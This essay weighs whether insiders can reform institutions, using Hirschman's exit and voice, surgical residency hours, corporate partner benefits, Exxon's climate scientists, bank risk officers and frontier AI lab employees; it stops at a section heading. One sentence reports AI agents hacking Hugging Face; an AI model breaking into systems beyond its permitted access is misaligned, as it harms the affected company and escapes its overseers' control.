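# Can Insiders Reform the Institutions They Join? Evidence from Government, Industry, Armed Forces and AI Labs

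## The question, and how one could tell that an insider changed a decision

An insider reformer tries to change an institution's decisions or aims while working in it. Military officers have tried this, as have civil servants in agencies whose policies they opposed and engineers in firms whose products they thought unsafe. In the 2020s, people who worry about artificial intelligence have faced the choice of whether to do the same, because the companies they worry about most are also hiring them. These companies, often called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

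In 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how advanced AI might affect the world. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thought himself well suited to the work and expected to learn a great deal, but he recognised that colleagues and money might distort his views and that outsiders might read his presence as an endorsement of the company.

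One view is that insiders change decisions. Companies settle much of what they do in drafts, test plans and meetings that no outsider sees, and an employee can catch a mistake before executives have announced a plan and feel bound to defend it. Employees also know things that outside critics have to guess at. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, urges safety-minded staff to resign in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), but he concedes that they have far more information and resources than the public. If every employee with doubts left, the same meetings would take place with fewer objections.

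The rival view is that the job changes the insider more than the insider changes the institution, while the institution benefits from the insider's reputation. Bengio describes something like this in his own past, writing that for years he played down colleagues' warnings about AI because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a warning from some experts the organisation consulted that lab employees may change their minds simply through the influence of the people around them. The guide advises against making influence over a company's decisions a main reason to join.

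Both views can be true of one person. A researcher may win a delay and later, by staying, reassure a legislator. This makes it hard to judge insiders in general, so it is more useful to start with single decisions, which have dates and documents to check.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most writing on this choice uses terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who think a firm, an association or a state is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or argue for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that leads some of them to stay and argue when they could leave.

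Exit and voice affect each other in two opposite ways. Easy exit can drain voice, because the people who would have complained have gone. But a credible threat to leave also strengthens voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might really walk out. Clark, Golder and Golder turned the second effect into a formal model in 2017, which *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), a review of how political scientists have used Hirschman, sets out and criticises. The model concerns citizens and governments, but it carries over to staff. Suppose a researcher wants a concession that is worth *b* to her, and leaving would cost her *e*. Conceding would cost the company *c*, and losing her would cost it *d*. Her threat works only if

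*e* < *b* and *c* < *d*.

She must value what is at stake more than what she would give up by leaving, and the company must lose more if she leaves than if it gives in.

These quantities differ greatly between people at the same institution. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most elite AI researchers drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and quotes an OpenAI investor's opinion that chief executives must put safety first to keep such people. For these researchers, *d* is very large. A junior employee is easier to replace, which lowers *d*, and may have shares that vest only after some years, which raises *e*; 80,000 Hours calls this "golden handcuffs". It is even possible for *d* to be negative, as in Hirschman's example of the public school, whose officials might be glad when complaining parents moved their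 children elsewhere. Some managers would presumably also be glad if a persistent critic on the safety team left.

The model, though, starts with groups that have already organised, and this gap matters for staff. *Taking Voice Seriously* argues that people often organise because they have no way out, as when a government multiplies the price of the water they have to drink. On that account, voice can be strong when leaving is either easy or very hard, and weaker in between. A well-paid researcher who could leave, but only by giving up a great deal, may be in that middle range.

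Leaving also achieves little when every alternative has the same fault. If all the big carmakers sell unsafe cars, a buyer who switches brands puts little pressure on any of them. A researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another over a danger that all the labs share is in much the same position.

Hirschman came to think that he had underrated voice. In a 1980 article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he noted that he had treated exit as generally involving no loss, except where loyalty was present, and voice as typically taking time and effort, which biased the comparison against voice. Employees usually do lose something by leaving. Brian Barry had objected in 1974 that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, so a person can also leave loudly or stay silently. Joe Benton left loudly, giving his reasons in public two weeks after resigning, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety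 team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He also announced that he would join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. People who stay or leave silently are much harder to study.

### Legitimacy, decoupling, cooptation and absorption

While Hirschman's terms describe what the unhappy member does, four others describe what can happen on the institution's side. A restaurant can illustrate all four.

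Legitimacy is outsiders' belief that an institution deserves trust and needs no restraint. Diners who see a hygiene certificate in the window do not ask to inspect the kitchen. Decoupling is keeping a policy, title or team for show while the work goes on as before. For example, cooks may sign the cleaning rota every night whether or not they have cleaned. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations gain legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival by adopting the formal structures society expects of them, and that they decouple these structures from daily work to keep that legitimacy. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* reviews how, as more organisations adopt an expected structure, the expectation grows stronger and the organisations become more alike. So when every company in an industry has a safety department, imitation may explain it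 as well as any insider's persuasion.

Cooptation means bringing critics into an institution so that they stop threatening it. The classic source is Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency. For example, the restaurant's owner hears that a neighbour is about to complain to the council and offers the neighbour a seat on a customers' panel, and the neighbour never complains. Absorption means that an insider's aims or conduct come to match those of the institution. For example, a cook who arrives from a stricter kitchen throws out anything past its date for the first month, but by the end of the year sniffs out-of-date food and uses it, as everyone else there does.

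The last two are easy to confuse. The neighbour on the panel may still think the kitchen is filthy but has stopped acting on that belief in public. The cook has come to accept the kitchen's way of working, perhaps without anyone intending it. Someone judging a case needs to know which has happened, because a coopted critic who resigns goes back to being a critic, while an absorbed one may see no reason to resign.

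### A four-part test

To say that an insider changed a decision is to make four claims:

1. Objection: the insider objected, to someone with a say in the matter, before the decision was final.
2. Change: the decision changed.
3. Cause: it changed because of the objection.
4. Replacement: the person who would probably have held the job otherwise would not have achieved the same.

The objection is usually the easiest to establish, if somebody wrote it down at the time. It has to be a real disagreement, because an employee who asks for and gets what the chief executive already wanted has not demonstrated any influence.

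To tell whether an insider changed a decision, one has to know what the institution had planned before. A new policy is weak evidence on its own, because an institution can adopt a policy and carry on as before, which is known as decoupling. Better evidence is a change in what the institution did, such as a product released later than planned, a contract the company turned down, or a test that engineers ran and acted on.

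For most claims that an insider changed a decision, the hard part is showing cause. OpenAI's turn towards regulation in 2026, as Curi reports it, is an example. Some researchers had openly criticised a pro-AI political group, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees say they helped bring this about. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the speed at which the company's own technology is advancing ultimately drives its positions. People close to the companies add that executives were responding to political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents, and that with some regulation looking inevitable, companies preferred to shape it. The objections and the changes are both public, but there are at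 least three possible explanations for the changes. A source close to the US administration supported the staff's account, complaining that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That source had no motive to flatter the researchers, but may have had one to make the company look weak.

The replacement question is what would have happened without this insider. If the decision had a 60% chance of changing with the insider in the job and a 50% chance with the likely replacement, the insider contributed ten percentage points, however dramatic the meeting was. 80,000 Hours discusses replaceability in response to people who say that harmful work at a lab does not matter because somebody else would do it. It finds this argument weak because a job offer is some reason to think that the candidate will do the work better than the runner-up, and because replaceability is usually too hard to model. Both points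 are fair, but neither helps a reformer much. Being better at the job does not make someone more willing to object, and anyone who takes credit for a change is already making a claim about what the replacement would have done, whether or not they can model it.

There are usually some clues, such as what the previous holder of the post did, how colleagues in similar posts behaved, and whether the rules of the job would have obliged anyone to raise the alarm. Where the pressure was collective, as when more than 1,000 employees of several labs backed a petition on the pace of AI development in 2026, the useful comparison is with a workforce in which few people held such views, rather than with the same workforce minus one signatory.

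The four-part test measures an insider's influence over a decision. An insider can pass it and still have done more harm than good by taking the job, because they also do the institution's ordinary work and add to its reputation.

### Why reformers' stories mislead

The public seldom hears about failed objections, because someone who raised a concern, lost the argument and went back to work has little to publish. Contracts can also limit what insiders say. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Carlsmith negotiated a milder arrangement with Anthropic, under which he can write freely about AI in general but needs the company's approval for anything specifically about his work there. An employer can reasonably want this, but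 it means that any account of whether he changed something at Anthropic will probably need the company's approval.

The distortion can also make insiders look less effective than they were. People who resign in public have a reason to describe reform from inside as hopeless, and someone who won an argument over an unreleased product may be unable to tell anyone about it.

Reformers also choose where to work. Carlsmith wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. If many people choose this way, the companies with the most reformers will behave more cautiously than the rest even if the reformers change nothing. A comparison between labs would then show a strong link between safety-minded staff and careful conduct, but only because the careful conduct attracted the staff.

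Timing is also hard to interpret. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation over the fear that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to the risk in the following days. Calls by the heads of AI companies for a slowdown added to that attention. But there had been other alarming incidents in the weeks before. Benton, writing two days after Coxon's announcement, pointed to hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents that had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The order of events can't show whether the resignation moved the executives or the incidents moved both Coxon and the executives.

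Outside pressure can also come from competitors. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to produce their own within the following year. Any employee at those two companies who had been asking for such a framework could have sincerely believed that they had brought it about.

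### What different kinds of evidence can show

The usual kinds of evidence on the questions of cause and replacement are, roughly from weakest to strongest, memoirs, matched case comparisons, panel studies and natural experiments.

Memoir, including interviews and resignation letters, is good evidence of the objection, because the author was there and can say who objected, to whom and in what words. The author often knows less about cause than it seems, because the people who decided may have had reasons they never mentioned. Memoir is weakest as evidence of absorption. In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee who holds shares in the company reported hardly ever thinking about the effect on those shares when arguing internally for commercially costly steps. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The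 employee accepted the general point and named some likelier sources of bias, including friends at work and a stable, high-status job, but remained confident that the shares mattered very little. Introspection could not settle how much they mattered. Memos and minutes written at the time are better evidence than recollection, because nobody can revise them to fit how things turned out.

A matched case comparison looks at two institutions, or two decisions within one institution, that are as alike as possible except that only one had an active reformer. Unlike a memoir, the case without the reformer gives some idea of what a replacement would have done. But with only two cases, any other difference between them might be the real explanation for a difference in outcome, and the researcher may have known the outcomes when choosing the pair.

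Panel studies follow many organisations over several years and compare each with its own past. If injuries fall from 40 to 30 a year at factories that appoint a safety officer, and from 40 to 34 at factories that do not, the officers can take credit for at most four of the ten injuries avoided, because the other six would probably have been avoided anyway. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between organisations, such as one firm's having always been careful, but not the effect of events that hit only some of them. For example, a fatal accident may lead a firm both to appoint an officer and to replace its machines, and the officer will then get credit for injuries that the new machines prevented.

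In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary rule decides which organisations get the insider. A law might require every firm with 250 or more employees to have a compliance officer. Firms with 245 and 255 employees are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their conduct after the law takes effect is probably due to the law. Natural experiments provide the best evidence on cause, and they also deal with the problem that reformers choose their employers. But the result is an average, so it does not show whether a particular officer achieved anything. It also does not show whether anybody objected to anything, which researchers have to learn from memos and memoirs. And an officer whom a firm was legally required to appoint may behave quite differently from someone who joined to change the organisation.

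The stronger methods mostly can't be used to study frontier labs. There are only a handful of these companies, they differ in many ways, and no rule has assigned safety-minded staff to some of them at random. Evidence from larger populations of firms and agencies has to fill part of the gap, though labs may be too different from these organizations for the findings to apply.

### An invented example

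Suppose Ana, a researcher at an AI lab, tests a model that the lab plans to release on March 10. She finds that it gives usable help with breaking into hospital computers. On March 3 she writes to the head of product and asks for a delay. The lab releases the model on March 31, after further tests and a fix.

Ana's dated email clearly shows that she objected. The decision also changed, since the release plan gave the earlier date and the model that customers received includes the fix. It is harder to tell how much of the change her email caused. A server fault on March 5 would by itself have delayed the release to March 17, and the head of product's message to staff mentions both the fault and the email. Ana can therefore take credit for the fix and for at most two of the three weeks of delay.

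The lab's rules required whoever held Ana's job to run the same test, so a replacement would also have found the problem, but might not have pressed for action. Ana's predecessor found similar faults in two earlier models, recorded them in an appendix and asked for nothing, which suggests that Ana made a difference. But a colleague on another team had drafted much the same email and deleted it when he saw hers. If his email would have had an even chance of winning the same delay and fix, her expected contribution is one week of delay and half the credit for the fix.

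## Quiet advocacy from an ordinary job

Most people who try to change an institution from inside have no formal power to do it. Their employers hired them for other work, such as running a personnel office or designing products, and they press for change alongside it. Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, called some of these people tempered radicals: people committed both to their organisation and to a cause, community or ideology that differs fundamentally from the organisation's dominant culture and may conflict with it.

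The two commitments conflict. *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing on the idea, describes the resulting ambivalence as uncomfortable enough that people often want to escape it. They can leave, or they can assimilate, which is a form of absorption. Tempered radicals stay without assimilating and put up with the discomfort.

Meyerson and Scully began with 30 interviews with people in occupations from neurosurgeon to secretary. From 1995, Meyerson interviewed another 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who described themselves as change agents. *The Tempered Radicals* (Meyerson, 2004) summarises the tactics they used.

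### From a day off to a staff campaign

The least risky tactic is to break with custom in one's own behavior. One department manager took the Jewish holidays off, although nobody else in his office did anything similar. His staff saw that they could observe their own holidays, and some took the practice with them when they were promoted. Eventually the company adopted a policy that allowed it.

Speaking up takes more courage, but people can limit the risk by choosing their words and timing carefully. *Tempered Radicalism* describes a Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company who thought its advertisements alienated Caribbean women by portraying them as housekeepers and nannies. She first rehearsed her complaint with trusted colleagues in another department. When she took it to the advertising group, the company quickly withdrew several campaigns.

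Others pursue what Meyerson calls small wins. One environmentalist persuaded her company to put recycling bins under desks, set computers to switch off automatically and buy fair-trade coffee. Meyerson thinks small wins may be the best protection against cooptation, because they remind people of what they care about. That may be true, but a company can grant such requests because they require little of it, and an employee with a long list of small wins may have changed nothing the company wanted to keep.

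Meyerson found that organising with others works better for a large and specific change, such as a new company policy, though it also leaves people more exposed. Barbara Waugh, a personnel director at Hewlett-Packard, learned that its executives had decided not to offer health and other benefits to the partners of gay employees. She first wanted to resign, but instead she collected stories from gay colleagues and their friends, including one from a man who could not talk at work about his partner's serious illness, and turned them into a 25-minute play. Thirteen employees performed it for the personnel managers and then for the chief executive. Staff put it on about 60 times in six months, and the company reversed its decision within that time.

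Waugh's campaign does fairly well on the four-part test. The objection and the change are both clear. Waugh said a personnel manager would have been expected to sell the executives' decision to the staff, which suggests that a replacement might have done so. It is less certain that the campaign caused the change. Employees had been raising the issue for a decade, and the executives may have been influenced less by the stories in the play than by its chorus, which read out the names of competitors that already offered the benefits.

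### Who is missing from the interviews

Meyerson's article tells four stories at length, and all four end in success, partly because of whom she interviewed. Suppose that 100 employees try to change their companies. Ten succeed, 50 leave, and 40 give up and stop thinking of themselves as reformers. A researcher who then looks for change agents still in their jobs will find the ten who succeeded and hear that patience and careful wording work, though the other 90 may have been just as patient.

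The accounts also come mostly from the reformers, and Meyerson did not compare their organisations with similar ones that had no such reformer. Her interviews are good evidence of what tempered radicals do and how it feels, but they can't show how often they succeed. Some of her subjects had more power than the label suggests. Rick Fox, for example, who reorganised work on a Shell oil platform, was its operations manager.

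### Two hospitals and one rule

Katherine Kellogg's research on surgeons does have a comparison case. Surgical residents, or trainees, in the United States used to work 100 to 120 hours a week. In 2002 campaigners for patient safety and residents' rights persuaded the body that accredits training programmes to set a limit of 80 hours, as Kellogg (2012) recounts in *Status-Based Countertactics to Block Social Movement Implementation and Microinstitutional Change*. It was unclear whether hospitals would obey the limit.

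In *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) followed two teaching hospitals, which she called Advent and Bayshore, for 15 months, starting before either had changed anything. They had almost the same number of surgical residents (43 and 41), organised the work in the same way, and responded to the rule with the same plan. Each set up a night team so that interns (first-year residents) could leave at about seven in the evening instead of nine and start at six in the morning instead of four.

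For this to work, interns had to hand over unfinished routine tasks, such as the paperwork for new patients, to more senior residents on the night team. Surgical custom forbade juniors to ask this of their seniors. When interns tried it, many senior residents and staff surgeons at both hospitals punished them by gossiping about them or putting less effort into teaching them. But 12 of the 28 senior residents whom Kellogg interviewed at Advent, and 11 of the 17 at Bayshore, privately supported the change.

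Before the night teams started, interns handed over routine work in none of the 36 shift changes that Kellogg tracked. Once habits had settled under the new system, interns handed over routine work in 91% of 35 shift changes at Advent and in none of 30 at Bayshore.

Kellogg attributes the difference between the hospitals to where the reformers could meet. At both hospitals they complained about the old guard over lunch, which gave them some confidence. But those at lunch usually worked on different teams, so they could not agree on how to divide up the work. At Advent, each surgical team's intern, two more senior residents and usually the night resident also met every afternoon, often in a private room. When the rota happened to put only supporters of the change on a team for a month, they could use these meetings to sort out problems. When an intern pointed out that he no longer had time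 to write patient notes before surgery, the night resident offered to write them, and the chief resident agreed that on busy nights the notes could wait until later in the day.

A night resident at Bayshore made an intern the same offer. When she was too busy one night to finish the notes, both the intern and the chief resident treated this as the intern's failure. Bayshore's afternoon meetings were held in a lounge where residents from other teams were using the computers, and usually only two members of the team attended. In the meetings Kellogg recorded in detail, Advent's all-supporter teams negotiated solutions to practical problems 55% of the time. Kellogg never saw this happen in the equivalent meetings at Bayshore, or over lunch at either hospital.

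This mattered when opponents on the night teams began to leave handed-over tasks undone. Operations were late or cancelled, and the staff surgeons complained. Advent's reformers kept handing over tasks because they had seen hand-overs work on their own teams. They also proposed replacing the most resistant night residents with an intern. After ten and a half months, the surgeons gave in. Reformers at Bayshore suggested the same replacement, but they stopped attempting hand-overs, so the surgeons had no crisis to resolve.

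Advent was also larger and more prestigious, which might explain the difference. But the rota assigned residents to teams at random, and Kellogg saw Advent's reformers attempt the change in afternoon meetings only on teams without opponents. If the hospital's culture or prestige had been responsible, she would have expected attempts on mixed teams as well.

Even so, the study is not very encouraging about insiders. These reformers had a rule that outsiders had won for them, their directors' support and extra staff at night, and half of them still failed. *Challenging Operations*, Kellogg's later book, added a third hospital, and two of the three did not make the change. Kellogg told MIT News that many trainees did not want shorter hours. Nationally, interns' hours met the limit in only a third of general surgery programmes in the rule's first year.

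### Employee networks and partner benefits

Many companies faced the decision that Waugh fought at Hewlett-Packard, so researchers can compare many more cases. In 1990 no major American corporation offered health insurance to the partners of gay and lesbian employees. By early 2004 more than 200 of the Fortune 500 did. Raeburn (2004), in *Working It Out*, surveyed 94 companies and interviewed members of 69 gay employee networks. She found that most of the companies that adopted the benefits did so only after pressure from groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees.

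That the pressure came first does not prove that it was the cause. Chuang, Church and Hu, in *Effects of Movements and Opportunities*, tested this on 933 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1990 and 2002. For each year, they took the companies that did not yet offer the benefits and asked whether those with a formal gay employee group were quicker to adopt them. Their model was

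*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βX*).

Here *h*(*t*) is the rate at which the remaining companies adopt the benefits at time *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is the underlying rate they all share. *X* is a company's characteristics in the previous year, including whether it had an employee group, and *β* is how strongly each characteristic speeds up or slows adoption. After controlling for factors such as size, profits, industry, state law and how many similar companies had already adopted, they found that having a group increased the rate.

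A company with sympathetic executives may be quicker both to allow a group and to pay for the benefits, so the group could get credit for a change that the executives' views caused. Chuang and colleagues tried to correct for this by first estimating how likely each company was to have a group, based on facts such as its size and its state's laws. Those facts can easily miss a sympathetic chief executive. The result is better evidence than Waugh's story, but it does not settle whether the groups caused companies to offer the benefits.

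The numbers also limit how much credit the groups can take. The researchers identified 216 companies that had adopted the benefits by the end of 2003, but found only 82 in their sample that had a formal group before adoption. So more than half of the adopters probably acted without one. This is hard to reconcile with Raeburn's finding, unless informal networks led to many of the adoptions or the results differ because the studies covered different companies.

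An employee group made less difference where local gay rights organisations had their money concentrated in a few hands, which should have made it easier for them to coordinate. It also made less difference when campaigners' arguments in the press about the benefits' practical value were more favourable. Inside and outside pressure seem to have partly substituted for each other, so insiders probably mattered most where the company had the fewest other reasons to act.

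Competition for staff was another reason to act. When the big American carmakers announced partner benefits, a DaimlerChrysler spokeswoman mentioned the tight labour market, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Booming economy encourages more gay friendly companies*. A company that fears losing recruits may grant employees' requests without being persuaded by their arguments.

Still, workplace activism was often effective before any government mandate. Mary Bernstein and two collaborators found this in data on hundreds of corporations, law firms and non-profit organisations, as UConn Today describes in *LGBT Advocacy Within Companies Works*. Public statements seem to come later. Research reported by Rice Business found that Fortune 500 companies typically speak out on social issues only after public opinion has shifted or courts have ruled. An employee may therefore find it easier to change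 how a company treats its own staff than what it says publicly.

### Exxon's scientists

By 1977, scientists at the oil company Exxon were warning its executives about potentially catastrophic global warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared later temperatures with all 16 known projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. They showed average warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as the projections of independent scientists.

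The company's leaders had access to this work, and a 1982 briefing that included a warming forecast circulated widely among its managers. Yet in public the company exaggerated the uncertainties, disparaged climate models and suggested that nobody could tell when human-caused warming would become detectable. Its own scientists had correctly predicted that this would happen around 2000, give or take five years.

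Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits over the industry's conduct, so they are not neutral about the company. But anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record. A bigger limitation is that the study covers what the scientists knew and contains little about what they asked for. Many may have seen their job as forecasting and never pressed for a change in the company's public line, in which case they were not insider reformers. The company might also have behaved worse without them. The scientists did publish some of their projections in scientific journals, where other researchers could read them. The case does show that accurate warnings from a company's own experts may not be enough to make it act.

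### Whether the change threatens revenue

How much an institution stood to lose by agreeing probably best explains why some of these efforts succeeded and others failed. Partner benefits raised a company's wage bill somewhat but did not affect its products. They carried some commercial risk, since the Southern Baptist Convention organised a boycott of Disney over them in 1996, but they also helped with recruitment. If Exxon had publicly accepted its scientists' forecasts, it would have strengthened the case for burning less oil, its main product.

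Rick Fox's work on a Shell oil platform shows what a reformer in the same industry could achieve without asking the company to produce less oil. Fox got his crew to adopt goals that included protecting the environment and producing "every drop of oil as fast as possible". In 2001 an onshore gas storage facility needed repairs, and the platform would have had to burn off its gas if it had kept running. The crew shut the platform down and did their own repairs at the same time. They avoided the emissions and still met their production target.

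Revenue can also work in a reformer's favour. Staff surgeons brought paying patients to Advent, and for most of a year they opposed the new hand-overs. They gave way when the dispute began to disrupt their operations, because resisting the change was now hurting them more than accepting it would. A threat to leave works under the same condition, but these reformers met that condition by staying and persisting.

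No researcher has varied the threat to revenue while holding everything else constant, and these cases differ in other ways. Bayshore's reformers threatened revenue no more than Advent's did, but they failed because they had no suitable place to meet. A low threat to revenue seems to make success possible but doesn't guarantee it. It also helps to have an outside rule, a competitor that has already made the change, and colleagues whose cooperation the change requires and who can meet without its opponents.

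On this evidence, a researcher at a frontier lab who asks for one more test before a release is in a position somewhat like Waugh's, provided the test fits the schedule. Asking the lab not to release its most profitable model at all is closer to the Exxon case, and a private warning will probably not be enough, even if it is accurate.

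## Formal risk and compliance posts: do they reduce risk?

Most of the reformers described so far had to fit their efforts around another job. An organisation can also appoint someone whose whole job is to restrain it, such as a compliance officer, a head of safety or a bank's chief risk officer, who is responsible for limiting how much the bank could lose. These officers have staff and a place in meetings, and their colleagues are not surprised when they object.

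The best data on whether such posts reduce risk come from large American banks, but three careful studies of these banks disagree. One found that risk officers were associated with more risk, one found that they were associated with less, and one found no difference. Banks are a useful test because they make money by taking risks, so an officer who limits risk will sometimes reduce profit. There are also enough large American banks to compare, and their accounts and share prices are public.

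### Risk officers and the growth of derivatives

In the early 2000s, after a series of corporate scandals, the US government introduced rules to make companies control their risks. Many banks responded by promoting risk experts to their top executive teams. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin examined what happened next by studying derivatives at the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan.

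Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, according to a summary by the University of Toronto. These were credit derivatives, and privately negotiated options and swaps. The other party to such a contract may fail to pay, or the bank may be unable to get out of it at a fair price. Banks with a risk officer were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. If they had simply been expanding all their trading, their use of these older derivatives would probably have grown too.

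JP Morgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between then and 2008, according to Newswise (2017). The whole market in credit derivatives was growing fast, and the bank would probably have bought many more anyway, so this increase does not measure the officer's effect.

Pernell and her colleagues suggest two ways risk officers could have increased risk. One is that the officers had their own agenda. Risk managers gained influence in the crises of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when bank leaders saw less need for them. To show their value, they began to present themselves as able to raise profits by maximising risk-adjusted return, the return a bank earns for each unit of risk.

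Suppose a bond strategy would earn $10 million and could lose $5 million in a bad year, while a swap strategy would earn $30 million and could lose $10 million. The bonds earn $2 for each dollar at risk and the swaps earn $3. An officer who wants to limit losses will prefer the bonds, but one who wants the best risk-adjusted return will prefer the swaps, even though the bank could lose twice as much. Pernell told Newswise that risk officers came to believe a bank wasted shareholders' money if it took less risk than it was permitted, and to see derivatives as a way to reach the limit.

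The other explanation is that staff police their own risk-taking less because someone else has been appointed to do it, which Pernell and colleagues call organisational licensing. The idea comes from research on moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something dubious. In a bank, trading-desk managers may conclude from the appointment that risk is now someone else's responsibility.

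Licensing can make an appointment harmful even if the officer is diligent. Suppose traders consider 100 dangerous trades a year and turn down 40. After the bank appoints a risk officer, the traders relax and turn down only ten. The officer blocks 20 of the other 90. She can point to 20 decisions that her objections changed, but the bank now stops 30 dangerous trades instead of 40. The four-part test would miss this because it covers one decision at a time, and the damage is in trades that never reached her.

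Holdings of derivatives would rise in much the same way under either explanation, so the banks' accounts cannot show which one mattered more. Some banks may also have already planned to expand into complicated derivatives, which would have given them good reason to hire a risk officer first. The plan would then explain both the appointment and the rise in derivatives. Many Canadian banks also appointed risk officers before the 2008 crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether the Canadian officers had a different agenda or whether chief executives and investors controlled them better.

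### An index of strength and independence

By 2008, knowing that a large American bank had someone in charge of risk was not very informative, because they all did. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, therefore measured how much importance each bank gave to the job. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From annual reports and other filings they built a risk management index with six components:

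1. whether the bank has a chief risk officer, or someone with an equivalent responsibility for the whole bank;
2. whether that person is an executive officer;
3. whether that person is among the bank's five highest-paid executives;
4. the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
5. whether the board committee that oversees risk includes at least one independent director with experience in banking or finance;
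6. whether that committee met more often during the year than the average for all the banks.

Banks differed much more on the components than on whether the post existed. Even in 2009, the risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives at only 43.5% of the banks. In about 69% of the yearly observations over the whole period, the bank's risk committee had no independent director with financial experience.

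To combine the six, Ellul and Yerramilli used principal component analysis. For each year, this method puts the components on a common scale and adds them up with weights:

index = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₆*z*₆.

Each *z* is a bank's scaled score on one component, and each *w* is that component's weight. The weights are the ones that spread the banks' totals as widely as possible when the squared weights must sum to one. A component that tends to be high when the others are high therefore gets a large weight. The researchers don't have to decide whether pay matters more than the number of meetings. However, the weights depend on which components occur together, so a component can get a large weight without reducing risk.

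Some of the pay figures were also estimates. Companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, so where the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed pay just below that of the fifth. Where a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay if it was known, and otherwise a similar estimate. They argue that this makes weak risk functions look stronger than they were, and so makes a link between strong risk functions and lower risk harder to find.

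Their main measure of danger was tail risk, which captures how badly a bank's shares do on its worst days:

tail risk = −(average daily return on the worst 5% of trading days in the year).

A year has about 250 trading days, so this covers the worst 12 or 13. The average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on those days.

Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. When the researchers compared different banks, an index one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical gap between banks, was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself in other years, the figure was 13.2%. A 13.2% reduction would shrink an average fall of 4.7% on the worst days to about 4.1%, which is useful but would be unlikely to save a bank that was about to fail.

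The differences were larger in the financial crisis. Banks whose index had been one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Their annual share returns were about 42% higher and their return on assets about 89% higher, and a smaller fraction of their loans went bad. The 89% is relative to average bank profits in two very poor years, so it may not represent much money. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these figures because the crisis-year comparison cannot control for lasting differences between banks.

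### Whether caution explains both

A cautious bank may give its risk officer more power and also take less risk, without the officer making any difference. One of Ellul and Yerramilli's tests suggests that this is at least partly true. The American banks hit hardest by Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade and did not strengthen them any faster. Banks seem to have fairly fixed attitudes to risk, which affect both what they buy and whom they promote, rather than adjusting their controls to their experience.

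The link with tail risk held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so banks' fixed attitudes to risk cannot explain all of it. But a near miss could still have led a board both to promote the risk officer and to order the traders to take less risk.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index after 2000 from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. One bank's change of attitude should have little effect on what the others did. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. But banks of similar size often have similar businesses and face similar supervision, and either could have reduced their risk directly. They concluded that a change of attitude was unlikely to explain the whole link, though they thought both explanations were important in practice and hard to separate.

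They also tried to find out whether the officer or the board mattered more. In the crisis years, higher return on assets was associated mainly with the officer's relative pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee. Over the longer period, the officer's pay was the better predictor of tail risk when they compared different banks, but neither predicted it when they compared each bank with itself over time. So the evidence for the index as a whole is much stronger than the evidence for specific advice such as "pay the risk officer more".

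### When the law required the posts

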